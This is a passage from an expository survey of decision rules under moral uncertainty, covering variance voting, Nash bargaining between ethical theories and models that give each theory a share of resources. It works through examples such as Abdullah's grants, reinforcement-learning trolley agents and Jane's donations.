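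Without the rat experiments (a₄), the standard deviations are 4.08 on the all-animals theory and 4.50 on the humans-only theory. Disease eradication beats cash transfers by 5 points (1.22 standard deviations) on the all-animals theory and loses by 1 point (0.22) on the humans-only theory, so it wins comfortably. Adding the rat experiments raises the all-animals standard deviation to 28.4 but the humans-only one to just 4.76. The 5-point advantage is now only 0.18 standard deviations, while the 1-point disadvantage is 0.21. Abdullah therefore funds the cash transfers, although the only new information is that someone has applied to do something worse than disease eradication on both theories. Whoever draws up the list of applications could use this effect to influence which one gets the grant.

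Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring variance only over undominated options. An option is undominated if no alternative is better on one theory and at least as good on every other. This excludes a₄, so disease eradication wins again.

Small changes can undo this repair. Suppose the migraine research would do slightly more for people than Abdullah thought. If it scores 9.9 on the humans-only theory, the cash transfers still dominate it and it has no effect. If it scores 10.1, it becomes the best option on that theory and counts towards the variance. The cash transfers then win by 1.04 to 0.98, even though nobody would seriously consider funding the research in either case. A tiny credence in another theory can also change the result. Suppose Abdullah has 1% credence in a theory that favours a₄ and scores the other three options equally. This theory gives him no reason to prefer cash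 transfers to disease eradication, but he funds the cash transfers because a₄ is no longer dominated.

### Measuring over all possible options

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scale once, using all the decisions a person might face. Abdullah's fourth application would then make no difference, because he would already have included the possibility of such research when he set the scale.

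Because this version fixes the scale across decisions, it also allows one choice to be much more important than another on the same theory. If one instead recalculates the variance for each decision, differences in stakes vanish whenever there are only two options, since the better one always scores +1 and the worse one −1. The diner with 80% credence that animals do not count would then eat the meat, however bad that is on the other theory.

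A fixed scale also prevents cycles of choices. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. If she rescales the theories for each pair of options, she chooses B over A and C over B, each with 70% of her credence in favour, but A over C with 60%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method that rescales theories separately within each decision can produce such cycles.

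The drawback is that the person needs a way to weight all possible options. Counting them equally doesn't work, because the number of options depends on how finely one describes them. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with the Borda count in a trolley case, where flicking a switch beats doing nothing by 0.50 to 0.40. If the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and one counts these as two options, doing nothing wins by 0.60 to 0.50. Variance voting has the same problem. A weighting can solve it by dividing an option's weight when one divides the option, but the person still needs a basis for assigning the weights.

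Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probabilities used to calculate variance from the person's fundamental prior, the credences she would have before any evidence. If they used her current credences, the scale would shift as she learned and acted, and she might choose an option knowing that she would later wish she had chosen another. Hardly anyone could say where disease eradication falls in the distribution of all possible acts under such a prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, and say they are offering a standard for correct choices, not a method for making them.

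The missing information can matter a great deal. If a theory simply divides options into permitted and forbidden, and forbids a share q of them, the gap between the two groups is 1/√(q(1 − q)) standard deviations. That is 2 if it forbids half of all options, but about 1,000 if it forbids one in a million. In the second case, a person with 1% credence in the theory would give the gap a weight of 10, enough to outweigh a difference of ten standard deviations on a theory she was almost sure of. So variance voting limits fanaticism less firmly than the phrase "equal say" suggests, and how well it does so depends on the weighting.

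Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that this version may only move the original problem to the set of all possible options. The winner can still depend on whether that set contains dominated options, which seems undesirable.

### A test with learning agents

Philosophers had defined variance voting for a single choice among options. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) adapted it for an agent that takes many actions in sequence. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agents a separate reward function for each moral theory and compared two rules for combining these functions.

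Under Nash voting, each theory has its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step the programs spend votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. The programs compete, and training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own strategy. Nash voting differs from the Nash bargaining solution. Under variance voting, the votes must instead reflect the theories' scores. An action's score on a theory is the total expected value of taking it, given how the agent will behave afterwards. The standard deviation is calculated from the variance of these scores, averaged over the situations the agent encounters.

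The environments were small grids with a runaway trolley heading for X people, where X ranged from 1 to 10. In the basic version, the agent can divert the trolley into one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won regardless of X, because each program spent its whole budget on its preferred action. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people at risk began to affect the outcome.

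Variance voting responded to the stakes even with one trolley because its scale came from many episodes with different values of X. In a simplified version with one choice per episode and X spread evenly from 1 to 10, the standard deviations are about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for the deontological theory. At equal credence, the agent diverts the trolley when X is above about 6.2. If the agent had recalculated the variance for each episode, the two theories would have tied for every X above 1.

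A second environment tested whether the agent would compromise between the theories. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, which scores −1 on utilitarianism and −4 on the deontological theory. It could also divert the trolley towards two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences were fairly close. Under Nash voting it essentially never did, although it sometimes compromised if the programs had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

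In a third environment, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the deontological theory. It never did so under either rule. But the extra option inflated utilitarianism's variance, so in many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing under variance voting, the same problem as in Abdullah's fourth application. Nash voting was unaffected. Ecoffet and Lehman considered deleting dominated options, but noted that a third theory with a small credence and a preference for doomsday would bring the problem back.

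Variance voting also becomes circular when an agent makes a sequence of choices. The variance depends on which situations the agent encounters, which depends on how it acts, which depends on the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two theories at equal credence in which the agent never settles on a path. Taking the path that one theory favours leads to a further choice that matters more on that theory than on the other. This raises the theory's variance and weakens its votes, so the other theory's path wins, and then the reverse happens. They suggested that an agent able to randomise between the paths could settle on choosing each half the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the loop by using a fixed prior, which does not depend on the agent's later actions.

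The paper also derives variance voting in another way. Suppose every theory has the same budget, the cost of a vote is its square, and votes must be a rescaled copy of the theory's scores. If the sequence of situations is fixed, a theory that spends its whole budget ends up dividing its scores by their standard deviation. This derivation is close to the argument from Euclidean distance and likewise depends on squaring. In their main experiments with Nash voting, Ecoffet and Lehman instead set the cost of a vote to its absolute size, because squared costs made training less stable.

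These demonstrations were small, with simple networks and one training run for each variant, and Ecoffet and Lehman did not conclude that any one was best. Later work has tried other ways of combining theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) discusses MEC as a way to aggregate models based on different ethical theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues also deal with sequences of actions, but they use hypothetical retrospection, which assesses a decision by how it would look in hindsight under each possible outcome. They tested it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. Research on machines and moral uncertainty still cites Ecoffet and Lehman's paper, including *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) and *Accounting for Context* (2026).

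## Bargaining by the Nash solution

Variance voting keeps influence in proportion to credence but drops the negotiations. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and model the negotiations with a standard formula from economics. The formula identifies exactly which deals the theories would make, which Newberry and Ord left open. However, its answers depend on what would happen if the theories failed to agree, and that is hard to say.

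### The model

In economics, a bargaining problem arises when several parties could all gain by cooperating but rank the ways of cooperating differently. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the parties are the ethical theories in which a person has some credence. The possible agreements are the person's options and all the lotteries over them, such as a 30% chance of one option and a 70% chance of another. A lottery's score on a theory is the probability-weighted average of its options' scores on that theory.

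A theory's scores come from how it ranks gambles. The best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A compromise scores 0.7 if the theory ranks it equal to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best option and a 30% chance of the worst. Some theories treat risk differently, for example by ranking gambles only by their worst possible outcome. These theories have no such scores, so the model cannot include them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this awkward but point out that MEC has the same limitation.

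The remaining ingredient is the disagreement point, which is what each theory gets if there is no deal. If dᵢ is the score of the disagreement point on theory i, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution is the option or lottery a that maximises

[c₁(a) − d₁]^p₁ × … × [cₙ(a) − dₙ]^pₙ

among those that leave no theory below its disagreement score. Each bracket contains a theory's gain from the agreement, and the credences are the exponents. John Nash's original formula of 1950 has no exponents and treats all the parties alike.

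Nash defended his formula by showing that only it meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. First, rescaling a party's scores must not change the result. Second, no alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Third, parties in identical positions must do equally well. Fourth, removing an option that would not have been chosen must make no difference. The asymmetric version drops the third condition, because theories with different credences are not in identical positions. The fourth is open to doubt. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that the best result a party could have hoped for may affect what it will settle for, even if the others would never have agreed to that result. Other solutions, such as Kalai and Smorodinsky's, replace the fourth condition with a different one, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave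 them for others to explore.

The formula needs no intertheoretic comparisons, because it depends only on the proportion by which an agreement raises or lowers each theory's gain, and that proportion is the same in any units. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten multiplies the product for every agreement by the same factor, so the order of the agreements stays the same. Moving the zero of the scale has no effect either, because the formula uses only differences from the disagreement point. In the meat-eating case, dividing one theory's scores by ten reversed the advice of MEC, but it would not change the Nash solution.

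Splitting a theory into two identical copies also changes nothing. If Sophie's 60% credence in utilitarianism becomes 30% in each of two copies, a gain of x contributes x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, as before. Near-copies also cause little trouble. In Harras's example, eight similar theories split their vote and let the disastrous option X win with 12% of the credence. Under the Nash formula with a worst-case disagreement point, X gets only about a 12% chance, because each of the eight theories gains almost as much from the others' favourites as from its own.

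### Opposed options and compromises

Suppose there are just two options, each of them the best on one theory and the worst on the other. Let the best score 1 and the worst 0, and let the disagreement point be the worst case for both theories. A lottery that gives the first theory's favourite a probability of q yields gains of q and 1 − q, so the solution maximises

q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p),

where p is the credence in the first theory. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore q = p. This is the random dictator lottery, the same one that Newberry and Ord's delegates expect, except that here the person really holds it. The diner with 80% credence that animals do not count would eat the meat with a probability of 80%, regardless of how bad that is on the other theory. With only two options, every theory's scores are 1 and 0, so the stakes have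 no way to enter the calculation.

Stakes within a theory can matter once there is a third option, or when the person settles several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's compromise, which scores 0.7 on both theories, is an example. Moving one percentage point of probability from the compromise to the first theory's favourite, A, raises the first theory's score by 0.003 and lowers the second's by 0.007. Both start at 0.7, so the move increases the product only if

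0.003p > 0.007(1 − p),

which means that p is above 0.7. By the same reasoning, shifting probability towards the second theory's favourite helps only if p is below 0.3. For any credence in between, the compromise beats every other option and every lottery, as it does under MEC on the same scale.

Outside that range the two rules differ. When p is 0.8, MEC on this scale chooses A, while the Nash solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of A. The Nash lottery gives the first theory an expected score of 0.8 and the second 0.47. Under the random dictator lottery the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so the theory with less credence gets the whole benefit of having a compromise available.

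It is odd for the stronger party to accept such a deal. It does so because the worst-case disagreement point gives it no credit for the 0.8 it could have expected without the compromise. If the random dictator lottery is the disagreement point instead, the first theory's score rises to 0.89, the second's falls to 0.25, and the chance of the compromise falls to 36%. If the person takes the most likely option rather than holding the lottery, as Newberry and Ord recommend, she chooses the compromise with the first disagreement point and A with the second, although her credences and options are the same.

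### If there is no deal

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. The buyer keeps the money, or the workers go on strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, so there need not be such a fact. They think the task is to find a disagreement point that makes the model's advice satisfactory, and they discuss three kinds.

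The worst-case disagreement point, called anti-utopia, gives each theory the lowest score it assigns to any option, or to any undominated option. The person may be unable to bring this point about, because the theories may disagree about which option is worst. The second candidate is the random dictator point. The third is set independently of the theories' scores, and might be the result of doing nothing or of doing whatever is best apart from morality.

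A disagreement point affects the outcome in two ways. It rules out every agreement that would leave some theory worse off, and it strengthens any theory that has little to gain from a deal. With two opposed options, scored 1 and 0 as before, the effect is easy to calculate. The first theory's favourite gets a probability of

q = d₁ + p(1 − d₁ − d₂),

or the nearest possible value if this is below 0 or above 1. In other words, each theory keeps its disagreement score, and credence divides what is left. Suppose that the two theories have equal credence, and that doing nothing scores 0.6 on the first and 0 on the second. Then q is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first theory gets an 80% chance with half the credence, because on that theory doing nothing is not so bad.

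When the disagreement point is doing nothing, a theory that recommends inaction can have a veto. Suppose a bystander must either push a man in front of a trolley or leave him alone, and one of her theories recommends leaving him alone. Any agreement that improves on doing nothing for the other theory makes things worse for this one, so the bystander never pushes, even if she is 99% sure that she should. Someone who thinks there is a deep moral difference between doing and allowing may welcome that. But theories disagree about whether there is such a difference, and a disagreement point that favours inaction takes a side before they bargain.

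The random dictator point looks more neutral because it depends only on the credences and on each theory's favourite option. But using it counts credence twice, in the disagreement point and in the exponents, which helps explain why the stronger theory did so much better in the example with the compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the point is not well defined when a theory has several equally good favourites that other theories rank differently. This must be common for theories that permit many acts and forbid a few.

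Abdullah's grants show how much can depend on the choice. He gives equal credence to an all-animals theory and a humans-only theory. On these theories respectively, cash transfers score 10 and 10, vegan leaflets 20 and 0, disease eradication 15 and 9, and the rat experiments −50 and 0. The third row assumes that funding nobody would score 0 on both.

| Disagreement point | Scores there (all animals, only humans) | Nash solution |
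|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all four applications | −50, 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst case over undominated applications | 10, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Doing nothing | 0, 0 | Disease eradication |
| Random dictator | 15, 5 | 78% chance of disease eradication, 22% chance of vegan leaflets |

Because the credences are equal, we can compare the plain products. In the first row, cash transfers beat disease eradication by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. In the second, they lose by 0 × 10 = 0 to 5 × 9 = 45. So the application that nobody would fund can divert the grant from disease eradication to cash transfers, as it did under variance voting. Here it does so by making a failure to agree look very bad for animals, which weakens the bargaining position of the theory that counts them.

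Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this sort of effect as a reason to calculate the worst case over undominated options only. They regard bargaining and variance voting as about equally good in this respect, since the same repair is available to both. The repair is also equally fragile in both. If the rat experiments scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory, they would no longer be dominated, and the cash transfers would win again. Even the random dictator point would not prevent this, because the rat experiments would now score highest on the humans-only theory. The disagreement scores would become −15 and 5.05, and the cash transfers would win by about 124 to 119.

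A disagreement point is still useful because it guarantees every theory a minimum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) relies on this guarantee in a different setting, where agents in distant parts of the universe try to cooperate but cannot communicate. Any compromise that cannot be improved for one party without harming another maximises some weighted sum of the parties' scores. But if the weights are fixed in advance, for example by equalising the variances, a party can end up worse off than with no compromise. This happens when two theories with credences of 60% and 40% favour opposite options. Variance voting always picks the first theory's favourite, so the second theory scores 0, whereas a random dictator lottery would have given it 0.4.

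That is a serious objection when the parties are agents who can refuse to take part. Moral theories cannot refuse, and if Sepielli is right, nobody can be unfair to them. So the reason to guarantee them a minimum has to be that the person would be wrong to disregard a view she takes seriously.

### Aversion to moral risk

Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising its logarithm,

p₁ log[c₁(a) − d₁] + … + pₙ log[cₙ(a) − dₙ].

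This rule resembles MEC but uses the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its score. The logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so increasing a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as increasing it from 2 to 4. The rule therefore tends to prefer moderate gains on every theory to a large gain on one and a small gain on another. Economists describe a similar preference about money as risk aversion, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe this one as aversion to moral risk.

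They illustrate it with two acts whose results may depend on an unknown fact, which could be the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the first act scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other. If it lands tails, the scores are the other way round. The second act scores 2 and 1 however the coin lands. Averaging over the coin toss, the first act scores 1.5 on both theories, while the second still scores 2 and 1. With equal credence and a common scale, MEC is indifferent, since both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. If the disagreement point is 0 on both theories, the Nash products are

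√(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 for the first act and √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41 for the second,

so the rule favours the first act. Unlike the indifference of MEC, this result does not depend on the common scale. If all the scores on one theory were ten times as large, both products would grow by the same factor.

Preferring the first act seems sensible, since it hedges between the theories. This hedging also allows the Nash rule to support splitting a budget between causes, which many donors do or feel drawn to do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed budget to divide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Each of two theories ranks a different cause as enormously better. Suppose that each theory's score rises linearly with the amount spent on the cause it favours. Under MEC, James should then give everything to one cause, unless the two happen to tie. Under the Nash rule with a worst-case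 disagreement point, if he has 60% credence in the theory that favours poverty, he should spend 60% on poverty and 40% on animals.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless find this aversion suspect. A lottery's score on each theory is an average, so a 60% chance of spending the whole budget on poverty and a 40% chance of spending it all on animals has the same scores as the certain split, and the Nash rule ranks the two equally. People who want to split a budget would not generally be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it, so their reason for splitting is not the kind of caution built into the rule. The rule guards against poor prospects for any theory before the coin is tossed, but it does not ensure that every theory gets something afterwards. It can also give the same rank to an act that will turn out either superb or terrible on every theory and an act that is sure to be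 fairly good on all of them.

One could defend the coin by arguing that if many people in James's position each tossed one, about 60% of their money would still go to poverty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a problem of coordination among donors, and that it is better to work out what one uncertain person should do before asking what happens if many people do it.

They suggest that either the scores in such cases do not rise in a straight line, or splitting is not as appropriate as it seems. If extra money does less and less good, MEC can recommend a split too, so donors' practice gives the Nash rule no special support. The Nash rule also no longer divides the money by credence in that case. If the score on the anti-poverty theory rises with the square root of spending while the other theory's score still rises in a straight line, the Nash rule gives poverty only 43% of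 the budget, although the credence in that theory is still 60%. On that theory, the first part of the budget does most of the good, so giving up the rest loses relatively little.

The preference for lotteries also conflicts with standard decision theory. If James has equal credence in the two theories, the Nash rule ranks giving everything to poverty and giving everything to animals as equally good, but ranks a fair coin toss between them as better than either. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation as an objection in itself, since any rule that truly differs from MEC must violate an axiom of expected utility theory. The violation does confirm that the Nash rule is not equivalent to MEC.

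### When an unlikely theory wins

Protection against fanaticism was one of the main attractions of a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt test the Nash rule with the case of Heiyau, who thinks that a creature's species is morally irrelevant but is almost sure that insects are not sentient. She learns that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, over a billion for every human. Even a tiny credence that they can suffer is then enough for her to spend nearly all her time and money on them, though she is almost certain that this is pointless.

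The Nash rule blocks the simplest way for an unlikely theory to dominate, which is by having very large scores. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so a theory that favours helping insects gains no influence just because there are many insects. If that theory has 1% of the credence and opposes a single alternative, a worst-case disagreement point gives its preferred option a 1% chance of being chosen.

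An unlikely theory can still win if the disagreement point is bad enough for its rival. Let the likely theory have credence p₁ and favour a₁, and let the unlikely one have credence p₂ and favour a₂. The Nash solution is a₂ for certain when

p₂/p₁ > [c₁(a₁) − c₁(a₂)]/[c₁(a₂) − d₁] × [c₂(a₂) − d₂]/[c₂(a₂) − c₂(a₁)].

The first fraction compares what the likely theory would gain if its preferred option were chosen with what it has already gained by avoiding disagreement. The second compares the unlikely theory's total gain from avoiding disagreement with the part of that gain that depends on this choice.

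Suppose the credences are 99% and 1%. On the likely theory, a₁ is better than a₂ by 1 unit, and a₂ is 1,000 units above the disagreement point. On the unlikely theory, a₂ is 1 unit above the disagreement point and a₁ is level with it. The right-hand side is then 1/1,000 × 1/1 = 0.001. The left-hand side is 1/99, or about 0.01, so the condition holds and a₂ is chosen outright, as the 1% theory recommends. Switching to a₁ would increase the likely theory's gain by only 0.1%, while the unlikely theory would lose all of its gain. If a₂ were 1,001 units above the disagreement point on the unlikely theory and a₁ were 1,000, the right-hand side would be about 1, and a₁ would be chosen outright. So a terrible disagreement point produces fanaticism only if it is much worse for the likely theory than for the unlikely one.

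Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, and the answer depends on the disagreement point. If Heiyau would otherwise do nothing, her case does not meet it. On the theory that insects do not count, helping insects is no better than doing nothing, so the denominator of the first fraction is zero and no credence ratio is large enough. The danger is greater if the worst case is taken over everything she could possibly do, including crimes against people that hardly matter on a scale dominated by insects. Compared with such crimes, the choice between two charities is trivial on the likely theory, much as the distance of 1,000 units made a difference of 1 unit trivial in the example.

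Heiyau's doubt is partly about a fact, which raises a further difficulty. In the model, each theory averages over factual uncertainty before the bargaining begins. On a theory that treats species as irrelevant, even a small chance that insects are sentient, multiplied by their enormous number, would therefore justify spending everything on them. If Heiyau had 60% credence in that theory and its rival favoured helping people, the Nash rule with straight-line scores and a worst-case disagreement point would send 60% of her budget to insects. The rule limits the influence of moral theories that she finds improbable, but not the influence of improbable factual claims that matter enormously on a theory she finds plausible.

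### From inferior to undecided

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared the bargaining approach mainly with "structural" versions of MEC, which set the scale of each theory from the spread of its scores, as variance voting does. In their 2019 preprint, they found that the two approaches handle dominated options about equally well. They thought the Nash rule somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but were unsure whether that was an advantage. They preferred MEC's attitude to moral risk, and also favored MEC because the Nash rule's advice can change when a person considers several decisions together instead of one at a time. They tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and named fanaticism as the most plausible ground for resisting that conclusion.

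In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer rank bargaining below MEC. They report that the Nash model does much of what supporters of a parliament had hoped for, but so does structural MEC, and which is superior is "an open question". In a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they say that bargaining is not obviously better than MEC but "neither is it clearly inferior".

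Despite the change of verdict, Kaczmarek and colleagues still raise both worries in the published paper, one about randomising and the other about how many decisions to consider at once. They think the worry about randomising does not affect a version in which the person takes the option most likely to emerge from the bargain. They also reject all the proposed disagreement points in favour of one where each theory already owns its share of the person's resources.

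## Giving each theory its own share of resources

If each theory owns part of a person's money and time, each spends its own part when the theories cannot agree. Plant sketched this idea in July 2022, in an essay he described as "fairly rough-and-ready". Lloyd gave a formal version the same year, and had finished a first draft before he read Plant's essay. The two then worked together on the moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues.

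In all three versions, each theory has a representative who is certain that the theory is true. The representative gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in the theory, may use it in any way the person could, and may sign contracts with the other representatives.

### Deworming or soup kitchens

In the case Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up, Jane is about to give away her fortune. On one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and on another, she should fund local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first and 40% in the second. The theories' representatives have nothing to trade, since each wants only to fund its own charity. So 60% of the money goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

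Kaczmarek and colleagues regard this split as close to common sense. They admit it helps that the two charities do not affect each other's work and that both theories treat the donation as a high-stakes decision compared with the others Jane will face.

MEC gives everything to one charity. Suppose that, on each theory, every percentage point of the fortune scores 5 if it goes to the favoured charity and 1 if it goes to the other. If d is the percentage that goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

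0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Expected choiceworthiness, which MEC maximizes, rises with every percentage point of the money given to deworming, from 308 at the 60–40 split to 340 when deworming gets it all. If Jane's credence in the first theory fell to 49%, MEC would give the whole fortune to soup kitchens. It would do the same if her credences stayed the same but the second theory's scores were twice as large. MEC can recommend the 60–40 split only by coincidence, for example if extra money for each charity does less and less good at exactly the right rate.

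### When the shares cancel out

Simply dividing the money works badly when the theories' projects conflict. In another case, Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people gravely wrongs them even if they are happy. She can fund a fertility initiative that leads to two more births, a contraception initiative that leads to two fewer, or malaria nets. The nets do some good on both theories, but the fertility initiative is best on total utilitarianism and the contraception initiative is best on anti-natalism. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite, the two initiatives cancel out, and the result is no better on either theory than if Jane had done nothing.

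The representatives need a contract, because knowing each other's plans does not help. The utilitarian representative does best by funding fertility, and the anti-natalist one by working against it, whatever the other does with its half. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma, because each party does what is best individually but together they do worse.

Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the total utilitarian score as 10f − 10c + 3m and the anti-natalist score as −10f + 10c + 3m. Both are 0 if there is no deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which simplifies to

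9m² − 100(f − c)².

The product is largest when all the money goes to nets, which gives each theory a score of 3. MEC gives the same result if we assume the scores share a common scale. If the anti-natalist scores were ten times as large, all the money would go to contraception under MEC but still to nets under the Nash solution.

Plant points out that the representative of a theory with £1,000 might refuse to compromise with the representative of one that has only £1. But representatives can make partial deals. Suppose Jane has 80% credence in total utilitarianism. Without a deal, fertility gets 80% of the money and contraception 20%. This gives a utilitarian score of 6, so the utilitarian representative would reject an agreement to spend everything on nets. The Nash solution gives about 56% to fertility, 44% to nets and nothing to contraception, which raises the utilitarian score from 6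 to 6.9 and the anti-natalist score from −6 to −4.3.

This calculation uses Nash's original formula without exponents, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do. Credence has already determined the shares, so using it again as an exponent would count it twice. However, the result then depends on the number of theories. If Jane's utilitarianism is split into two identical theories with 40% credence each, its gain enters the product twice, and fertility's part of the budget rises from 56% to 60%.

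Lloyd's bargaining rule, Position Maximin, avoids this problem. It considers only deals that leave no party worse off than having no deal and that cannot be improved for one party without harming another. A party's satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of these eligible deals that it likes no more than that deal. The rule selects the deal that makes the least satisfied party as satisfied as possible. In the 80–20 case, the eligible deals give fertility between 43% and 69% of the money, and the rule selects the midpoint, which is again 56%. Adding a copy of a theory changes nothing, because the copy is always as satisfied as the original.

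Position Maximin also needs only rankings of the possible deals, so it can include theories that rank gambles by their worst outcome, which the Nash formula leaves out. Its weakness is that the fraction of deals a party likes less than a given one depends on how one measures the resource. Lloyd has to assume that one measure is privileged, such as hours of work rather than hours squared.

### Trading money for time

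Representatives can also exchange different kinds of resources. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. She divides her credence between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations. On the global health theory, the world most needs donations to health charities, while on the other it most needs people like her to do climate research.

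At the start, each representative owns a share of Kathleen's savings and working hours. The future-oriented representative can trade its money and wages for some of the other's hours. Kathleen might then spend part of her working life on climate research and the rest as a software developer, and donate everything she can spare to global health. If climate research requires a full career, the future-oriented representative may not have enough to trade for all the other's hours. Kathleen would then work full-time in software and divide her donations by credence.

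### What ownership changes in the bargaining

In the ownership models, the disagreement point follows from the idea of property, since owners who make no deal spend what they have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead proposed choosing a disagreement point based on the advice it yields.

The difference matters when some theories are more averse to risk than others. When James divided his budget between poverty and animals, the worst-case disagreement point left the anti-poverty theory with 43% of the money despite its 60% credence, because its score rose with the square root of spending. Lloyd treats such a theory as averse to risk and shows that it also loses out under the random dictator point. On that theory, a guaranteed 36% of the budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, since √0.36 = 0.6, so its representative will accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Greaves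 and Cotton-Barratt's formula then gives it only about half the budget. If each theory owns its share, the anti-poverty theory already has 60% for certain, and it keeps 60% because neither side can gain without the other losing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is cautious.

When every score rises linearly with funding, however, owning 60% of the budget is worth exactly as much as a 60% chance of getting all of it. Ownership then has the same faults as the random dictator point. Even if Abdullah could fund his applications in part, rat experiments that scored 10.1 on the humans-only theory would still shift the money from disease eradication to cash transfers, because that theory's representative would plan to spend its half of the budget on the experiments.

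### Extreme and demanding theories

Giving each theory its own share of resources is a simple answer to fanaticism. Plant imagines an Against Hell Foundation that reliably converts people to a religion which, if true, saves them from eternal damnation. Under MEC, even a tiny credence in that religion could divert a donation from malaria nets to the foundation. If theories own shares instead, a religion with a credence of 0.1% controls only £10 of a £10,000 budget, however valuable saving a soul would be.

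The protection is weaker when the unlikely theory's favourite project does great harm according to the likely theory. Suppose a theory with 1% credence favours a project and, according to the other theory, each pound spent on it undoes the good of £50 spent well. The likely theory's representative would give up as much as half the budget to prevent this spending. Suppose also that the unlikely theory values a harmless project just as highly and places no value on the likely theory's project. The Nash solution then gives the harmless project 26% of the budget.

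The other claimed advantage is that ownership limits how much morality can demand. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him to donate the money, which could save a child's life. He is confident in a common-sense morality that permits him to buy the car, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give away most of what he can spare. Both views permit giving, while keeping the money may be gravely wrong. So if George takes moral risk into account, it seems he must give, however little credence he has in Singer's view. In the marketplace, Singer's representative can donate its own share but has nothing to trade for the rest, so George may spend the rest on the car. Plant estimates that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view would give away about 10% of their resources, perhaps slightly more.

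This result depends on an extra stipulation. If the common-sense theory is indifferent between the car and the donation, giving everything is a Pareto improvement on the split. One of Nash's conditions rules out any outcome that can be improved in this way, so George would again have to give everything. The formula cannot settle the matter, because the common-sense theory gains nothing from any deal and the product is always zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore stipulate that both outcomes are acceptable.

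### Changing one's mind

Shares depend on credence, so they change when the person's beliefs do. Lloyd thinks people should make each decision as if they had always had their present credences and evidence. Suppose one theory's representative gave up money last year in return for a larger share this year, and the person has since come to reject that theory. On Lloyd's view, the theory loses most of its claim to repayment, because nobody should be ruled by the "dead hand" of past credences. But the representatives make their contracts believing that they will be strictly enforced, so they are deceived, much as Newberry and Ord's delegates are.

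Plant worries that a representative who expected to lose credence would oppose further study of ethics. Lloyd replies that every representative is certain of its own theory and so expects further study to support it. In his example, two theories with equal credence can compromise on an option that scores 900 on both, although each theory's favourite option scores 1,000. An infallible oracle offers to reveal which theory is true. Each representative expects to win the whole budget, so both would give up any amount below 100 units to find out. MEC sets the same limit. Oddly, though, the marketplace reaches it through two expectations that cannot both be correct.

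### Where the shares come from

The main objection to these models is that they assume a proportional division of resources when they ought to derive it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credence determines bargaining power, and the resulting division may or may not be proportional. The ownership models start with proportional shares, so Jane's donations unsurprisingly end up proportional. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their model "builds in" this response.

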